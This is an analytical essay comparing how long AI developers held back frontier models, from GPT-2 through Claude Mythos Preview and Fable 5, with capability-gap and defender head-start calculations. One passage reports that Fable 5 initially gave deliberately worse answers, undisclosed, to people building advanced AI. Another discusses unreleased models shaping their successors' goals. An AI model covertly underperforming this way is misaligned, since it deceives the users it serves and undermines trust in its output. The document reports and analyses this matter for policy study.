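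| Commercial planning | GPT-3.5: OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT | The popular product | Inferred from the sequence of events |
| Fear of prompting rivals | GPT-3: OpenAI held back the paper | Disclosure | One interview |

Most of the delays had more than one cause. Misuse, server capacity and pricing all contributed to DALL-E 2's gradual opening, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 175 days was due to each. There is no documented cause for the year that Gopher was held.

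Of the five causes of delay, peer review has the clearest dates and is the easiest to avoid. DeepMind avoided the wait by posting preprints of AlphaZero and MuZero. Rivalry could also shorten a delay, and probably did before the GPT-2 announcement.

GPT-2 is the only system here that its developer held back mainly for fear of misuse and then released in full. It is therefore the only precedent in this group for a safety delay that ended, and the waits for AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't count as further examples.

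### How fragile the baseline is

With only six systems, the median for general access changes a lot when some are removed. It lies between 261 and 504 days without the two AlphaFolds, and between 244 and 333 days without GPT-3 as well.

The record also combines two developers with different release habits. OpenAI opened four of its six systems to everyone, while DeepMind opened two of eleven, both versions of AlphaFold. The overall median of "never" therefore mostly describes DeepMind. But other developers also withheld models. Shevlane noted in GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers had kept many of the previous year's most capable models to themselves.

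The worst problem with using these intervals as a baseline is probably that they come from famous systems. People remember AlphaGo because it won and GPT-2 partly because OpenAI withheld it, so a list of famous systems favours successes and conspicuous delays. It is easy to overlook quieter releases, such as that of the first GPT-3.5 model. A fair sample would include every large model the two companies trained, and only the companies could compile that list.

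For judging later chatbots, the relevant rows are the language and image models, rather than the game and protein systems. Keeping a Go program private deprives players of a training partner, while keeping a language model private leaves outsiders unaware of abilities that could affect many kinds of work. The arguments for and against release also differ. Only four of the language and image models reached general access.

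### Equal delays and unequal gaps

A wait in days also says nothing about how far AI advanced in the meantime. If a developer improves its models steadily and holds each one for the same time, outsiders are always behind by:

**Capability gap = months held × progress per month**

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. In 2026 it found that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gives a rough conversion of 2 points per month, although the comparison did not involve internal models.

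At that rate, a six-month hold leaves outsiders 12 points behind. At half the rate they would be 6 points behind, and at double the rate, 24. If progress ran at 4 points a month, a developer that wanted to keep the gap to 8 points would have to release within two months.

The gap grows even faster if progress speeds up during the wait. Suppose a company gains 2 points in the first month, and each later month's gain is 25% larger than the one before. After six months it has gained about 22.5 points, instead of the 12 it would have gained at a steady 2 points a month.

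A small gain on such an index may matter more than a large one if it crosses some practical threshold. AlphaGo's improvement between its first two matches shows more concretely how large a gap can open in five months.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a job at a leading AI company would teach a well-connected outside researcher about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. They add that the same period could contain far more news once AI begins to speed up its own development.

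### Three later claims

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, according to Buck and Anders. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it on the day it was announced, so the wait was roughly 210 days for both disclosure and general access. That is an ordinary wait before disclosure compared with earlier models, and it equals the shortest possible wait before general access for DALL-E 2. Critics can fairly say that the public met ChatGPT without knowing that OpenAI already had something much better, but not that GPT-4 was unusually slow to come out. Buck and Anders also say that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a system known as Q\* already existed. Q\* may have been an early version of the method, in which case OpenAI held the finished o1 for less time.

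In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Game Board has been Flipped*, warned of a "trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment". A reader asked whether there was such a trend, and thought the waits had been steady or getting shorter. The post's reasons for expecting longer waits, such as secrecy and the value of using a strong model to improve smaller ones, are explicitly speculative, and it includes no series of dates. The earlier record tends to support the reader. OpenAI's two public systems of 2022 took 212–333 days to reach everyone, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 took 278–749. But those are only four systems from one company, and the dates available for newer models were too imprecise to settle the question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. He didn't specify which of two versions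 he meant, and they had come out about seven and three months earlier, so the wait could have been anywhere from two to nine months. Buck and Anders think competition has since made companies quicker to release, though one with a secure lead could slow down again. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release.

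*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that delaying public release can do harm if a company keeps using the unreleased model to build the next one. The first model would then influence the goals of its successor, and a safety check just before public release would come too late. The essay advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that release helps competitors speed up their own research. The 17 systems can't test the main argument, because none of them could have taken over AI research. They do support the secondary point that outsiders fall behind in their understanding, as forecasters did while Gopher was secret. But prompt release would not remove the risk from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers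 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "unreleased models" from models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, whether or not the public can use them too. A release interval measures only how long a model stays unreleased.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview the first since GPT-2?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this was largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to help them repair their software.

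Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* called Anthropic's model the first major language model since GPT-2 whose general release was delayed for fear of disrupting society. Zvi's *Claude Mythos* claimed more broadly that it was the first model other than GPT-2 "at first not being released for public use at all".

| Version of the claim | True? | Reason |
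|---|---|---|
| First model since GPT-2 with no public release at first | No | DeepMind never released Gopher or Chinchilla |
| First model since GPT-2 that a developer withheld over misuse | No | OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE in 2021 |
| First language model since GPT-2 with access limited partly for safety | No | OpenAI vetted GPT-3's users and their applications |
| First major language model since GPT-2 kept from the general public mainly because of its stated dangers | Probably | DeepMind gave research aims as well as risks for Gopher |

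Zvi's version is also wrong about GPT-2, because OpenAI published the smallest of the four models on the first day. Understanding AI's version is close to the last row and holds up if GPT-3's waitlist was something different. Whether it was is a matter of judgement, since OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for controlling access.

Anthropic's motives may also have been mixed. Understanding AI points out that the company was short of computing power and charged partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its previous best model. Keeping the model from competitors could also have protected a lead. According to the system card, Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the decision, so the company used its discretion, as OpenAI had in 2019.

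OpenAI had little evidence of danger to offer when it announced GPT-2, but Anthropic had much better evidence for Mythos Preview. Shevlane describes an "identification problem" for any developer that wants to delay a release, which is that it must pinpoint an ability that is both risky and not already widely available. Anthropic could cite specific software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that one, in the security-minded operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had managed two. The test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have taken over anyone's computer.

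### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. OpenAI had taken 264 days with GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| First use by outside partners | About 11 weeks after disclosure | On disclosure |
| General access | Day 264, same model | Day 63, newer model with restrictions |
| Weights | Day 264 | Not published |
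| Developer's case for opening | No strong evidence of misuse | New safeguards |

The two waits measure different things, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview, which stayed restricted while partners could move on to its successor. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a new model, with Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) is therefore right about the level of ability, but not about the model itself, when it says that Anthropic went from restricting "this model" to releasing a public version in less than three months.

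The public also did not get all of the new model. Anthropic said in its launch post that separate AI systems screen requests to Fable 5 and send any about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the hacking ability was the main reason for the original restriction, and on day 63 only partners could use it. GPT-2's users got the whole model on day 264, including the means to remove any limits.

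*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 also initially gave deliberately worse answers to people building advanced AI, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic changed the model so that it openly refuses or hands over to a weaker one. With restrictions like this, the date of general access no longer shows when outsiders could use what the developer had.

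It is also uncertain how long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic saved copies at various points in training, so the final version may date from after that day.

Public access then stopped after three days. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, so it suspended both models. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 85 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. Nothing on record suggests that a government delayed any of the 17 earlier systems in the baseline.

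### What the head start was worth

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models such a head start mathematically. It works only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of *d* a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *a*, and the window lasts *t* years, Commey's assumptions imply:

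**Chance of success = d / (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))**

Commey's baseline sets *a* at 0.95, meaning that sophisticated attackers need just over a year on average. With a window of 63 days, defenders succeed about 60% of the time if they take two months on average to install a repair, and 27% of the time if they take six. The attackers' rate is an assumption, and Fable 5's filters probably kept the window open for longer than 63 days. But speed of repair clearly matters, and when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired.

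In the same model's baseline, ordinary defenders need about 17 months to find a substitute for a withheld AI model, longer than sophisticated attackers need, so withholding it can leave defenders without one for longer. Opportunists with few skills have almost no alternative and lose the most, as they probably did with GPT-2.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates early access using the abilities of five real models, including Mythos Preview. When only defenders got the newest model and attackers stayed one generation behind, the frequency of attacks fell from 0.34 to 0.26. The benefit came from the gap between the two sides, not from how capable the models were. A fixed head start therefore helps more when models are improving quickly, provided defenders can act in time.

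### Later restricted models

According to GovAI, companies released Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. By early summer, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the US government had also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 had themselves chosen to delay release.
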